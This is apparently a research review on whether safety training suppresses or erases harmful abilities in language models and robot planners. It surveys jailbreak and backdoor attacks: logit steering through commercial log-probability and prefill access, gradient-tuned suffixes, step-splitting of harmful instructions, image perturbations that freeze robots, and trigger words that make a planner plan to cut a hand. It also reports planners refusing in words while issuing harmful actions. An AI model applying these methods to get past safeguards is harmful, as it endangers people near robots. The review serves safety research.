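An attacker can also change a model's logits without using a second model. *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026) compares a model's logits under a safe instruction and an unrestricted one, then subtracts the difference as the model writes. It tests this on seven model families. Because the attack uses no second model, the harmful knowledge can't come from one. But the attack also forces the reply to begin with "Sure", so its results combine the effects of the subtraction and the forced word.

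### JULI: steering by output probabilities alone

Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025), in *JULI*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, replace the small language models with a much simpler component. BiasNet is a network with fewer than 1% as many trainable parameters as the model it attacks. It takes in the model's log probabilities for the next token and outputs a number to add to each of them:

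log *p*_attack = log *p* + *B*(log *p*)

Wang and colleagues trained BiasNet on 100 harmful questions with answers. It learns roughly when to push the model away from refusal, based on patterns in the probabilities. In an analysis of 100 attacked replies, it barely changed the probabilities at most positions but changed them strongly at a few, typically at the start of a sentence.

The strongest version of the attack reuses part of the target model's weights. A more limited version works through a commercial service, provided the service returns the log probabilities of the five most likely next tokens and lets users submit a partly written reply for the model to continue. The attacker's software can then choose each token on its own computer, append it to the reply and request the five candidates for the next position, so that the provider's model continues a reply it would not have started.

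Wang and colleagues use a language model to score each reply from 0 to 5 on how useful it would be for doing harm, and they call this the Harmful Info Score. The table gives average scores on AdvBench. The forced opening was a short phrase of agreement.

| Target | Access | No attack | Forced opening | JULI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Weights | 0.04 | 1.74 | 3.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | Weights | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3.44 |
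| Llama 3 8B | Five log probabilities | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Five log probabilities | 0.02 | 1.29 | 1.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Five log probabilities | 0.06 | 1.21 | 3.19 |

The abstract gives a higher figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.19 out of 5, from an older scale on which a plain refusal already scores 1. Wang and colleagues consider that scale too lenient because replies gain points for merely agreeing to help. Two of them rated 120 replies by hand, and the newer score matched their ratings much more closely than the older one did. But the newer score still averaged 1.88 on those replies, compared with 1.48 for the human ratings, so the figures in the table may be somewhat high.

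The forced opening barely affected Llama 3 8B, which seems to conflict with VulMine's 97% success rate for a forced opening on the same model. VulMine used a longer opening and a simpler judge, and either difference could have a large effect on the success rate. No single success rate for forced openings should therefore be treated as a property of the model.

JULI is the most informative of the three attacks about suppression because its added component, BiasNet, receives probabilities but not the text of the request. Details specific to a topic therefore have to come through the target model. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of BiasNet to write replies alone, without adding its output to the model's own log probabilities. Those replies were mostly gibberish and scored between 0.07 and 0.88 on four open-weight models. Combining BiasNet with those models' own probabilities produced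 replies that scored around 3.5, so the models must have supplied most of the difference.

Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. Wang and colleagues report that more than 85% of the tokens in a set of harmful answers were among the five that several models ranked highest, and they take this as a sign that the models still know the answers. But much of any English text is easy to predict from the preceding words, so the figure would need a comparison with harmless text, or with a model that had never learned the harmful material. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the attack works better on more knowledgeable models, since it scored higher on Gemini 2.5 Pro than on Flash. This is only a reasonable guess, because it rests on two models whose safety training may also differ.

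The JULI experiments also tested Emulated Disalignment. One target was a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins to produce harmful text. Compared with the ordinary model, this defence reduced JULI's score from 3.44 to 2.35 with access to the weights, and from 2.21 to 0.75 with five log probabilities. Emulated Disalignment scored 3.02 against the ordinary model and 3.36 against the defended one. As expected, the defence did not weaken this attack, because the undefended pretrained model generates the text.

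JULI is also much faster than VulMine. Wang and colleagues report that it takes an average of 0.71 seconds with Llama 3 8B on two workstation GPUs, so the attack could, in principle, run continuously on a planner.

A provider can make these attacks harder by withholding probabilities, but that may not be enough. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for attacking services that return only text. The method estimates the missing probabilities from repeated samples at selected points in the reply.

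## Do robot planners refuse harmful instructions in the first place?

Robot planners often accept harmful instructions, which limits how much an attack on the logits can add. In tests without any attack, planners refused between a third and nine tenths of instructions to hurt people, but few instructions to damage things. Many of the plans they produced for the accepted instructions failed during execution. Some models refuse in words while issuing the harmful action, and some planners have no way to express a refusal.

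### Refusal rates without an attack

For *BADROBOT*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wrote 277 harmful instructions for robots and gave them, without any disguise or persuasion, to a simple planner that picks actions from a fixed pool. The planner output a harmful action for 24% of the instructions with GPT-4o, 25% with GPT-4 Turbo, 39% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 49% with Yi-Vision. On a real robotic arm, with GPT-4 Turbo as the planner, 8 of 35 direct instructions led to the harmful movement. GPT-4 Turbo's results varied widely with the kind of harm, and it produced harmful actions for 24% of the instructions to injure someone and 79% of those involving sabotage.

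*AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a simulated home. It tested five models that take both images and text, using 450 instructions for each of three targets: people, the surroundings and the robot itself. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was a refusal. The last two columns of the table show how often the simulator completed the plan.

| Model | Refused: harm to people | Refused: harm to surroundings | Refused: harm to the robot | Completed: harm to surroundings | Completed: harmless tasks |
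|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V 9B | 90.0% | 27.6% | 33.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 11.6% | 21.8% | 14.2% | 67.1% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 60.2% | 4.2% | 7.8% | 12.2% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.4% | 3.6% | 5.1% | 16.7% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.2% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 22.0% | 70.1% |

GPT-4o refused most instructions to hurt people but only about one in nine instructions to damage the surroundings, so an attack that removed every refusal could change its response only in those cases. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

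A low completion rate is poor evidence of safety. GLM-4V completed under 5% of harmful tasks, but it did no better on harmless ones. The other four models completed about two thirds of harmless tasks and far fewer harmful ones, even when they had produced a coherent plan. This may be because the simulator does not support actions such as setting fire to curtains. Three of the models completed close to none of the tasks involving harm to people. GPT-4o's figure for these tasks is uncertain because the results table gives 11.33%, while the highest figure according to the text is Grok's 4.44%. The 11.33% may be a copying error, since it is also GPT-4o's figure for harm to the robot.

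Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated acceptance from execution more clearly in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*. They used Llama 3.1 8B as a household planner in the VirtualHome simulator and gave it 100 harmful instructions from the BadRobot work, covering physical harm, privacy, sabotage and fraud. The planner accepted fewer than 55% of the instructions of each type and carried out fewer than 30% of those it accepted, so at most about 16 of every 100 instructions led to a harmful outcome.

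Refusals were therefore only part of what prevented the harm. Huang, Yang and colleagues found that the planner also produced invalid plans, such as ones with conflicting actions. Changing the logits to block a refusal would not fix such a plan, because the model would still have to work out which steps are possible in that room.

They then rewrote the instructions by hand as series of harmless-looking steps, and acceptance rose sharply. The model had refused descriptions of harm more reliably than the movements that would cause it. A planner may accept such steps because it fails to predict their outcome, in which case its compliance is little evidence of suppressed harmful priors.

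Prompts that jailbreak chatbots get fewer harmful actions from robot planners than direct instructions do. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 such prompts, in five families, and found that they lowered the rate of harmful actions from 25% to between 1% and 14%. When a prompt did get past the refusal, the model tended to abandon its role as a robot and produce only text. Liu and colleagues' averages also show more refusals with chatbot jailbreaks in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and target, although they write that the jailbreaks made planners refuse less. A prompt attack may therefore fail on a planner more because of its wording than because the planner's safety training is strong.

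### How stable are the refusals?

A more recent planner refuses more often, at least when given written safety rules. In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model built for robot planning, on 1,121 unsafe tasks, each an instruction paired with a photorealistic image. With every task, they gave the model a "constitution", a numbered list of safety rules. The model refused 846 tasks, or 75%. They counted a plan as a refusal if it replaced the task with a safer one or removed the hazard first, which is a looser standard than requiring the planner to decline.

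They then used an image editor to add one everyday object to the scene and asked the planner again, trying 20 objects for each refused task. For 171 of these tasks (20.2%), at least one object made the planner comply. In one example, the planner refused to put travel bags beside a fire exit, but agreed once the scene also contained an orange.

With 20 attempts per task, some reversals would happen by chance. To measure this, Lin and colleagues repeated each task once with the original image, and 0.24% of the refusals changed. At that rate, 20 repeats would reverse at most about 5% of the refusals, well below 20.2%. The average success rate for a single added object was 5.68%, so most objects had no effect on most tasks.

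The choice of object hardly affected the success rate. On a subset of 192 tasks that included many of the easily reversed ones, objects that a model had chosen to encourage compliance succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 19.0% for objects from a fixed list. The task mattered much more. Planners tended to keep refusing when the instruction or the image made the danger obvious, and to comply when the danger came only from combining the two, as with ordinary bags and an exit.

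This experiment has two drawbacks as evidence about suppression. Many of its tasks could cause harm by accident, so a planner that complies may have overlooked the danger. The rules were also in every prompt, so the results do not show how many of the 846 refusals came from safety training and how many from the rules. An owner who controls the prompt could delete the rules without changing any logits. Lin and colleagues also did not use a robot, so they did not test whether the plans would have worked.

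### Refusing in words while issuing the action

A planner's reply often has two parts, a sentence for the user and a list of actions for the robot. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to attack someone with a knife. It put an apology and a refusal in the speech field, but a command to move the knife to the person in the action field. The robot's software reads only the action field, so the refusal would have had no effect on the arm.

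They call this a safety misalignment between language and action, and suggest that it arises because safety training contains many more refusals in ordinary prose than in code-like commands. The explanation is plausible, but they demonstrate the mismatch with a single exchange and do not report how often it occurs without an attack.

Studies of software agents, which call programs instead of moving arms, suggest that a mismatch between a model's words and its actions is not a rare accident. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that open-weight models sometimes issue a search request for harmful material and then decline in words. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat replies with tool calls on 2,304 prompts. The gap between the two reached as much as 66% of the requests that the model had refused in chat. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of how safely it used tools.

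Part of the cause seems to be a weakened refusal signal inside the models. In four of the five models in *Behavior Beyond Text*, the internal signal that accompanies a chat refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so the weakened signal cannot be the whole explanation.

This complicates the claim that alignment suppresses harmful plans. If safety training changed a model's sentences but barely changed its action commands, then it did little to suppress those commands, and an attacker can obtain them without access to the logits. To measure how much harmful behaviour an attack could restore, researchers would have to count refusals in the action field, because a judge that reads only the sentences would overstate how often the planner refuses.

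### Planners with no way to refuse

Some planners change the logits, or do something equivalent, as part of their normal operation. One is SayCan, the planner from *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* that ranks a fixed list of skills. It never lets the language model write freely, and it scores each skill as follows:

score(skill) = *p*(skill | instruction) × *p*(success | current scene)

The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next step. The second is the chance that the robot can complete the skill from where it is, as estimated by separately trained software. SayCan performs the skill with the highest score, adds its description to the text and scores the list again.

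Suppose someone tells such a robot to throw a glass at a visitor, and the language model assigns a probability of 90% to a sentence of refusal, 0.2% to *pick up the glass* and 0.1% to *go to the sink* (the numbers are invented). If the robot would succeed at the two skills 90% and 95% of the time, multiplying gives them scores of 0.0018 and 0.00095, so the robot picks up the glass. The refusal is not on the list of skills, so its probability does not affect the choice. The feasibility estimate does not prevent the harm either, because it measures whether the robot can pick up the glass, not what the glass is for. SayCan's list includes an entry that ends the plan, and choosing it at the first step would amount to a silent refusal, but it would have to outscore every other skill.

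Grammar-constrained decoding produces a similar effect one token at a time. A developer writes a grammar that defines valid output, such as a list of commands in the JSON data format. Before the model generates each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid output. As *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) explains, it sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity, so they cannot appear. This is useful for robots because their software cannot run a malformed command. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) notes that commercial providers such as OpenAI offer it as a standard feature.

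The mask does not in itself favour harmful actions, because it scales up the probabilities of all the remaining actions by the same factor. In the earlier example of a kitchen robot, the harmful action had a probability of 0.37% after training. If the grammar excludes refusal, that probability rises to 1%, and the safe alternative has the other 99%. If the grammar also excludes the safe alternative, the harmful action has a probability of 100%. The actions that the grammar still allows therefore matter more than the loss of refusal alone.

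VulMine's ban on words that begin a refusal works the same way, except that the attacker imposes it on purpose. A harmful first step under such a grammar, like one after a forced opening, is little evidence of what the model has retained, because even a model with no harmful priors would have to name a permitted skill.

### What structured formats do to refusal

A format can weaken refusals even when no mask forbids any words. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as a software agent with tools. The model refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

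The tool descriptions, particularly their format, caused most of the damage to the model's internal refusal signal. In chat, a harmful request had a 92.7% chance of producing a stronger refusal signal than a harmless one. Adding tool descriptions in JSON cut this to 74.0%. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the same descriptions as plain text, it recovered to 88.5%. Replacing the meaningful words with nonsense while keeping the JSON made little difference. They suggest that training on tool use teaches models to treat the JSON format as a cue to act.

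The models could still recognise many of the requests as harmful. Pan and colleagues had each of four models judge the request before acting on it. The average refusal rate rose from 23.8% to 70.6% when the judging step used plain-text descriptions, but only to 45.0% when it used JSON descriptions.

The drop to 3% should not be applied directly to robots. In the household planner of Huang, Yang and colleagues, the same model refused at least 45% of harmful instructions of each type, although the requests and the way the prompt presented the available actions were different.

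Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, come closer to the situation of a planner with a fixed list of skills. They turned 300 harmful questions into multiple-choice questions with four harmful answers and no option to refuse, and tested 14 chat models. On the Chinese versions, GPT-4o gave harmful help with 1% of the open questions and 31% of the multiple-choice ones. They then added a fifth option, to refuse, to the English versions:

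| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Adding a *refuse* skill to a planner's list looks like a simple improvement for the larger models, but it did little for Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in the table small enough for a typical robot to run on board. That model picked the refusal option in 2% of cases. In another 33.3% it ignored the options and refused in its own words, which it could do because the experiment didn't mask its output. A strict grammar would have blocked those refusals, and some of them might have become harmful choices.

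Training can address this weakness. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones. Harmful answers to 60 new questions fell from 65% to zero, and the model still answered harmless questions. The trial was small, but it suggests that developers can teach refusal in the format a planner uses. Refusal training in ordinary prose transfers less reliably. In a pilot for *Before Retrieval Begins*, it reduced harmful tool calls in Llama 3.2 3B but also cut harmless ones to 80.7%.

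These format studies tested chatbots and software agents, not robots. In the nearest test on a robot planner, Zhang and colleagues added a one-sentence request for complete, structured actions to each harmful instruction. The rate of harmful actions rose from 25% to 66% with GPT-4 Turbo and from 24% to 54% with GPT-4o. The request changed only the prompt, and the models could still refuse. To measure the effect of the mask itself, researchers would need to give one planner the same harmful instructions with and without constrained decoding, and with and without a refusal among the permitted outputs.

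## What have white-box attacks on robot planners shown?

White-box attacks have made robot planners write harmful plans, many of them workable, but they are weak evidence about what safety training suppresses. Some attacks get a planner to do something it would otherwise refuse. Others train a new behaviour into the planner, or disrupt a robot's control where there was no refusal to overcome. Only the first kind is evidence about suppression, and in the best-measured case the attack mostly cancelled safety rules that the researchers had written into the prompt. No published experiment seems to have changed a robot planner's logits directly.

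### Suffixes tuned with the model's gradients

Most white-box attacks on planners change the input text and leave the model unchanged. The attacker chooses a goal, such as getting the model to agree, and computes gradients, which estimate how much each possible change to the input would move the model toward that goal. Software uses the gradients to swap words in a suffix, a short string at the end of the instruction, until the attack works or the attempts run out. GCG attacks chatbots in the same way. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, but anyone can then read the finished suffix aloud to a robot that runs the same model.

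*POEX* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to robots. Its first version used 136 harmful instructions for a simulated Franka arm, such as breaking a vase or stabbing a person. Across three open-weight models, the attack success rate averaged 80%, but only 50% of the instructions produced a plan rated able to complete the harmful task.

A revision from August 2025 changes the attack, the scoring and the instructions, which now number 150. It reports that planners accepted about 70% of the attacked instructions and wrote an executable harmful plan for about 60%. Both figures come from scoring the written plans on a scale of 1 to 5, not from running them. The 70% includes plans that replaced the harmful task with a harmless one.

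In these tests, the planner's prompt contained added safety rules. The table compares the attack results with two baselines that used the same instructions without an attack, one with the rules and one without. Each cell gives the share of instructions accepted, followed by the share that produced an executable harmful plan.

| Model | Rules, no attack | Rules, GCG | Rules, POEX | No rules, no attack |
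|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.3% / 2.7% | 56.0% / 16.7% | 36.0% / 24.0% | 94.0% / 66.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 32.0% / 31.3% | 100% / 54.7% | 100% / 82.7% | 100% / 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.7% / 44.0% | 74.0% / 54.7% | 78.0% / 74.7% | 100% / 86.7% |

Without the rules (last column), all three planners accepted nearly everything and wrote more executable harmful plans than the attack obtained with the rules in place. An attacker who controls the prompt could therefore do better by deleting the rules. The suffix is useful to the attacker Lu and colleagues assume, who can only add words to the instruction.

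The attack runs the model under two prompts, one with the safety rules and one without, and compares the model's internal state at the last token of the input. It then searches for a suffix that makes the state with the rules resemble the state without them. Because the suffix is tuned to cancel the rules in the prompt, the attack's success is weak evidence about behaviour that safety training had made rare.

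### A better clue in the unattacked results

Lu and colleagues also gave the models the harmful instructions with a plainer prompt that did not assign them the role of generating code for a robot. Llama 3 8B accepted 16% of the instructions with this prompt and 94% with the usual robot prompt. The researchers attribute the difference to the role and to the robot prompt's worked examples of turning instructions into code.

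This is better evidence of suppression than the suffix results. Llama 3 8B's training led it to refuse most of these instructions when they were stated plainly, but it wrote executable harmful plans for two thirds of them when the prompt changed. The change required no retraining, harmful examples or white-box access.

The ability that the model retained despite its refusals may not be specifically harmful, though. A plan to break a vase uses the same grasping, lifting and releasing as a plan to move one, so for such tasks the model may have retained little more than the ability to plan.

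The pattern also varies between models. Ministral 8B accepted 97% of the instructions even under the plain prompt, so its training had suppressed very little. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 5% under the robot prompt with no added rules. It would have been the most informative target for the attack, because its refusals did not depend on those rules, but Lu and colleagues did not include it. Some detail of the set-up must strongly affect the 5% figure, because the paper's first version reported that the same model produced harmful plans for 87% of a similar set of instructions.

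### Why accepted plans fail

Lu and colleagues found that accepted plans often called functions that did not exist, put steps in the wrong order or sent the robot to the wrong place. In an example from the first version, a planner told to cut an apple might try to cut everything in view.

GCG is prone to such failures because it searches for an agreeable opening, which is enough to start a harmful essay but not to produce working code. Only 30% of the GCG-attacked instructions that Llama 3 8B accepted led to an executable harmful plan, compared with 55% for Ministral and 74% for Qwen. Ministral and Qwen were capable planners, completing over 97% of harmless tasks under the same safety rules.

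Lu and colleagues suspect that some remaining awareness of danger disturbs the model's reasoning when it plans harm. If so, safety training would be degrading harmful plans as well as blocking them. But their own comparison suggests that much of the loss came from the search. They kept GCG's gradients and changed only the test for stopping, so that the search continued until language-model judges approved the plan itself. The share of executable harmful plans rose from 54.7% to 63.3% for Ministral and from 54.7% to 65.3% for Qwen. With POEX's own gradients as well, it reached 82.7% and 74.7%. The models could evidently write better harmful plans than GCG had obtained from them. (Some of the improvement may be judging error, as with VulMine.)

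More plans fail when a robot tries to carry them out. Lu and colleagues tested six harmful instructions ten times each on a real Franka arm and ten times each on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The arm completed 55% of its trials and the humanoid 72%. The instruction to break a vase succeeded in 8 of 10 trials on the arm and all 10 on the humanoid, while the instruction to stab a person with a knife succeeded in 2 of 10 on the arm and 5 of 10 on the humanoid. Most failures were mechanical, such as a gripper that missed the object. The planner was GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model, and the researchers had tuned the suffixes on other models. The trials show that such suffixes can transfer to a planner whose weights the attacker doesn't have, but they are not a white-box test of that planner.

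*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026), which studies attacks through the text that describes a robot's surroundings, warns that counting harmful replies or altered plans can overestimate an attack's real effect. A test of whether alignment only suppresses harmful behaviour can also make the opposite error and underestimate what the planner is still able to do. If a planner abandons an attempt to break a vase, the robot is less dangerous on that occasion, but this isn't evidence that the planner has lost the ability to plan the act.

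### Diverting an innocent request

In *Exploring the Robustness of Decision-Level Through Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Embodied Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) started with an innocent request about objects in a picture of a simulated home, then tuned a suffix to make the planner do something unrelated. Of the 500 unrelated targets, 450 were harmless and 50 were harmful, such as breaking a mirror. An attack counted as successful if any step of the plan was similar enough in meaning to the target.

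People then judged whether the successful plans could work in the pictured room, but no robot or simulator ran them. The last column is the success rate for harmful targets multiplied by the share of those successful plans that people considered executable.

| Model | Harmless target reached | Harmful target reached | Harmful target reached with an executable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 97% | 92% | 72% |
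| Otter | 95% | 86% | 72% |
| TaPA | 72% | 22% | 16% |

This is weaker evidence of release than it first appears, because Liu and colleagues did not ask the planners for the harmful targets directly. There is therefore no refusal rate to compare with the attack, and the planners might have accepted many of the targets without a suffix. The case for release seems strongest for Llama 2, whose developers had trained it to refuse.

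Liu and colleagues noticed that successful suffixes often contained words from the target task, so they started each search with a suffix that included such words. Adding "mirror" and "break" to the end of an instruction, for example, would suggest the harmful act to the planner.

The harmless targets are a partial control. If safety training made harmful plans harder to reach, Llama 2 should show a clear gap between harmful and harmless targets. Its gap was only 5 percentage points, compared with 50 for TaPA, a Llama model fine-tuned on 15,000 planning examples. TaPA's low rate may be due more to its narrow training than to any resistance to harm. The experiment used only 50 harmful targets, so it mainly shows that an attacker with access to a planner's gradients can redirect it to a new task, whether or not that task is harmful.

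### An open model attacked from outside

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes its test of NVIDIA's Dolphins as white-box because the model's weights are public, but the attack, RoboPAIR, uses only prompts and replies, not the weights. Dolphins is a driving model that takes a short video and a text prompt and writes a driving plan. In RoboPAIR, one language model writes a prompt, a second scores the target's reply for harm, and a third checks that any commands in the reply exist on the robot. The first model then revises the prompt, for up to ten rounds.

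The researchers also tested two robots with closed planners, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal with GPT-4o and a Unitree Go2 robot dog that apparently uses GPT-3.5. They tried seven harmful actions on each system, five times each. The table shows successes out of 35 attempts. They developed RoboPAIR from PAIR, an attack on chatbots.

| System | Direct request | Repeated with less detail | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
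|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 5 | 35 | 9 | 35 |
| Jackal | 1 | 32 | 5 | 35 |
| Go2 | 3 | 34 | 17 | 35 |

The attacks on Dolphins succeeded only in text, since no vehicle carried out the plans, whereas attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 counted as successful only if the robot performed the actions. PAIR did badly on the Jackal partly because its prompts led the planner to misuse the robot's commands, which also limited GCG.

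The most revealing results are in the second column, where the researchers followed each refusal with a second request in the same conversation that named only the movements. A Go2 that had refused to deliver a bomb on its back would agree to walk forward one metre and sit down. The original request was still in the planner's context, so ignorance of the purpose cannot fully explain why it complied.

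Robey and colleagues conclude that robots controlled by language models are "fundamentally unaligned", even for people who make no effort to deceive them. That seems too strong for planners that refused 96 of 105 direct requests. The results fit Huang, Yang and colleagues' finding that their planner refused descriptions of harm more reliably than harmful movements. An attacker gains little from white-box access to such a planner, and a successful white-box attack would show little about suppression beyond what a second request had already shown.

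### Images that stop a robot

Attacks on VLAs often don't have to overcome a refusal, because an attacker can interfere with a robot's movements even when the instruction is harmless.

In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered the camera image so that a robot would stop moving and ignore its instructions. Many VLAs represent movements as tokens, just as a language model represents words, and have a token that ends the sequence or means "do nothing". The researchers used the model's gradients to search for image changes that would make this token more probable, altering each pixel by at most 4 steps on a 255-step scale.

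The attacker knows the model's weights but not what the user will say, so the image has to work for many instructions. To find such an image, the software alternates between two searches. It first replaces words in sample instructions with synonyms that make the robot less likely to freeze, then adjusts the image until the robot freezes anyway.

Wang and colleagues tested three VLAs on four sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The altered images froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and π₀ in 59.8%. Random noise of the same strength froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and the other two in none, so the careful choice of pixels mattered. With a limit of one step per pixel, the attack on SpatialVLA almost never worked. The researchers did not test a physical robot, where changes in lighting or camera angle might spoil the effect, although a frozen robot keeps its camera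 still, which helps the altered image keep working.

Freezing could be dangerous during surgery or on a road, but it has no bearing on whether safety alignment erases harmful behaviour or only suppresses it. Stopping is an ordinary output that all these models need at the end of a task, and training had not discouraged it as harmful. If someone asked the robot to hurt a person, freezing would be the right response. Wang and colleagues also review earlier attacks on VLAs, which steer the arm into wrong movements. Those attacks would count as releasing suppressed behaviour only if the VLA had previously refused to make the same movements.

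### A trigger word trained into the planner

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026, describes a planner trained to produce a harmful plan when a command includes a nonsense word. When a user told the robot to serve an apple and added the word, the planner produced a plan to put the apple on a cutting board, pick up a knife and cut a hand. A UR5e arm on a wheeled base carried out the plan with a toy knife and a toy hand.

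The attack works through a soft prompt and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. A soft prompt is a small set of learned vectors that software places in front of each instruction, and some robot builders use one to adapt a shared model to their own tasks. Al Nahian and colleagues used 64 vectors. Their attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies its training examples, and includes some examples that pair the trigger word with the harmful plan. After training, the attacker only has to get that word into an instruction.

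Al Nahian and colleagues trained the planner on 5,000 examples of household activities and tested seven language models, with two trigger words for each. The attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100%. The rate is the average share of the harmful plan's three steps (find the knife, grab it, cut the hand) that appeared in the output, so a plan with two of the steps would count as a partial success. Without a trigger word, harmful steps almost never appeared.

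There is much less evidence from executing the plans. The researchers ran plans for six household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, but report success rates only for ordinary instructions without the trigger. The attack hardly changed these rates. With Llama 2 7B, for example, the planner completed 68.8% of the tasks before the attack and 70.7% after. The researchers don't report how many times they tested the arm with the toy knife or how often it succeeded.

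This attack clearly inserts a behaviour, since it works about equally well with and without safety training. It reached 100% on GPT-2 Large and over 99% on GPT-J, which both date from before developers routinely trained language models to refuse, and the result on Llama 3.1 8B was about the same. The attack therefore cannot reveal what safety training suppressed.

The planner also only had to reproduce a plan it had seen many times in training. In another test, one trigger produced the knife plan and a second produced a plan to put a cat on a stove, each with a success rate of 99.1%, but the attacker had written both plans. Testing for harmful priors would have required training the trigger on one kind of harm and checking whether it also brought out harmful plans that were not in the training examples.

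### The missing test of logits

None of these experiments involved changing the scores from which a planner picks its next token. A limited search of papers posted since January 2025 also found no direct logits attack on a robot planner, although that does not prove that none exists. (VulMine's targets were all chat models.)

The gap may partly reflect how the field defines white-box attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes them as methods that use gradients to tune suffixes or individual tokens, and it lists POEX and the suffix attack by Liu and colleagues among the white-box attacks on task planners. Researchers who follow that definition would look for better inputs and might never consider changing the outputs. The term "logits-based" can also mislead, because the first version of *POEX* uses it for attacks that read a model's output probabilities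 to improve the prompt, without changing the logits.

Other recent work also focuses on the planner's external inputs. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) catalogues attacks that include malicious prompts that spread between robots and printed patterns that mislead a robot's vision. Huang, Yang and colleagues automated their method of splitting a harmful instruction into harmless-looking steps, using a second language model to prepare the attack offline. In simulation, it succeeded more than 80% of the time without knowledge of the victim's control system. Because prompts alone work this well, researchers who want to show that robots are vulnerable have little reason to tamper with logits.

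Researchers studying suppression have a better reason to change the logits, because a fixed change, unlike a tuned suffix, need not introduce words from the harmful task. They would need a planner that refuses harmful instructions without safety rules in its prompt, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the later version of *POEX*. They could lower the logits of the tokens that begin a refusal, let the planner write the rest, and run the resulting plans in a simulator. They would have to make the same change during harmless tasks, since it might make the planner fail at everything. If the harmful plans then worked about as often as the harmless ones, that would be the first direct evidence from a logits attack that safety training had left a robot planner's ability to plan harm intact.

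## How deep does refusal training reach inside a model?

In most models researchers have examined, refusal training is fairly shallow. It mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and a small change to the model's internals can turn off most refusals. Such a change contains no instructions for doing harm, so any harmful detail that appears afterwards must come from the model. This is evidence that training suppresses harmful abilities rather than erasing them, but it does not show that every such ability survived. Developers can make refusal deeper by training a model to stop partway through a harmful reply.

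### The first few tokens of a reply

The probability of a harmful reply is a product of two factors:

*p*(reply) = *p*(first token) × *p*(rest | first token)

Safety training can make a harmful reply a thousand times less likely by lowering only the probability of its first token. If the attacker forces that token, the rest of the reply is as likely as it was before training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

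To find out whether real models fit this description, they collected harmful answers to 330 instructions from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave each answer, one token at a time, to an aligned model and to its pretrained version, and compared the two models' predictions for the next token. At position *k*, the difference is

KL(π_aligned(· | *x*, *h*₁…*h*ₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | *x*, *h*₁…*h*ₖ₋₁))

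where *x* is the instruction and *h*₁…*h*ₖ₋₁ are the tokens of the harmful answer so far. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few positions than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted its continuation much as the pretrained model did.

This measurement uses the model's predictions directly, without a judge, so it is better evidence of suppression than most attack success rates. Like JULI's token rankings, though, it needs a comparison with harmless answers, because two models with different knowledge can still agree on predictable text.

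Qi and colleagues also forced the pretrained models to begin with a refusal. Without a forced opening, Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma to 85.4%. When the reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Both models had apparently learned in pretraining that help rarely follows an apology. Safety alignment therefore only had to make such openings likely. The aligned Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock phrases.

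The usual training methods do little to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In preference training, the reward depends on replies that the model generates. Once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, the model receives almost no penalty for what it would write after a harmful opening.

Shallow training is also easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. The updates changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of its replies.

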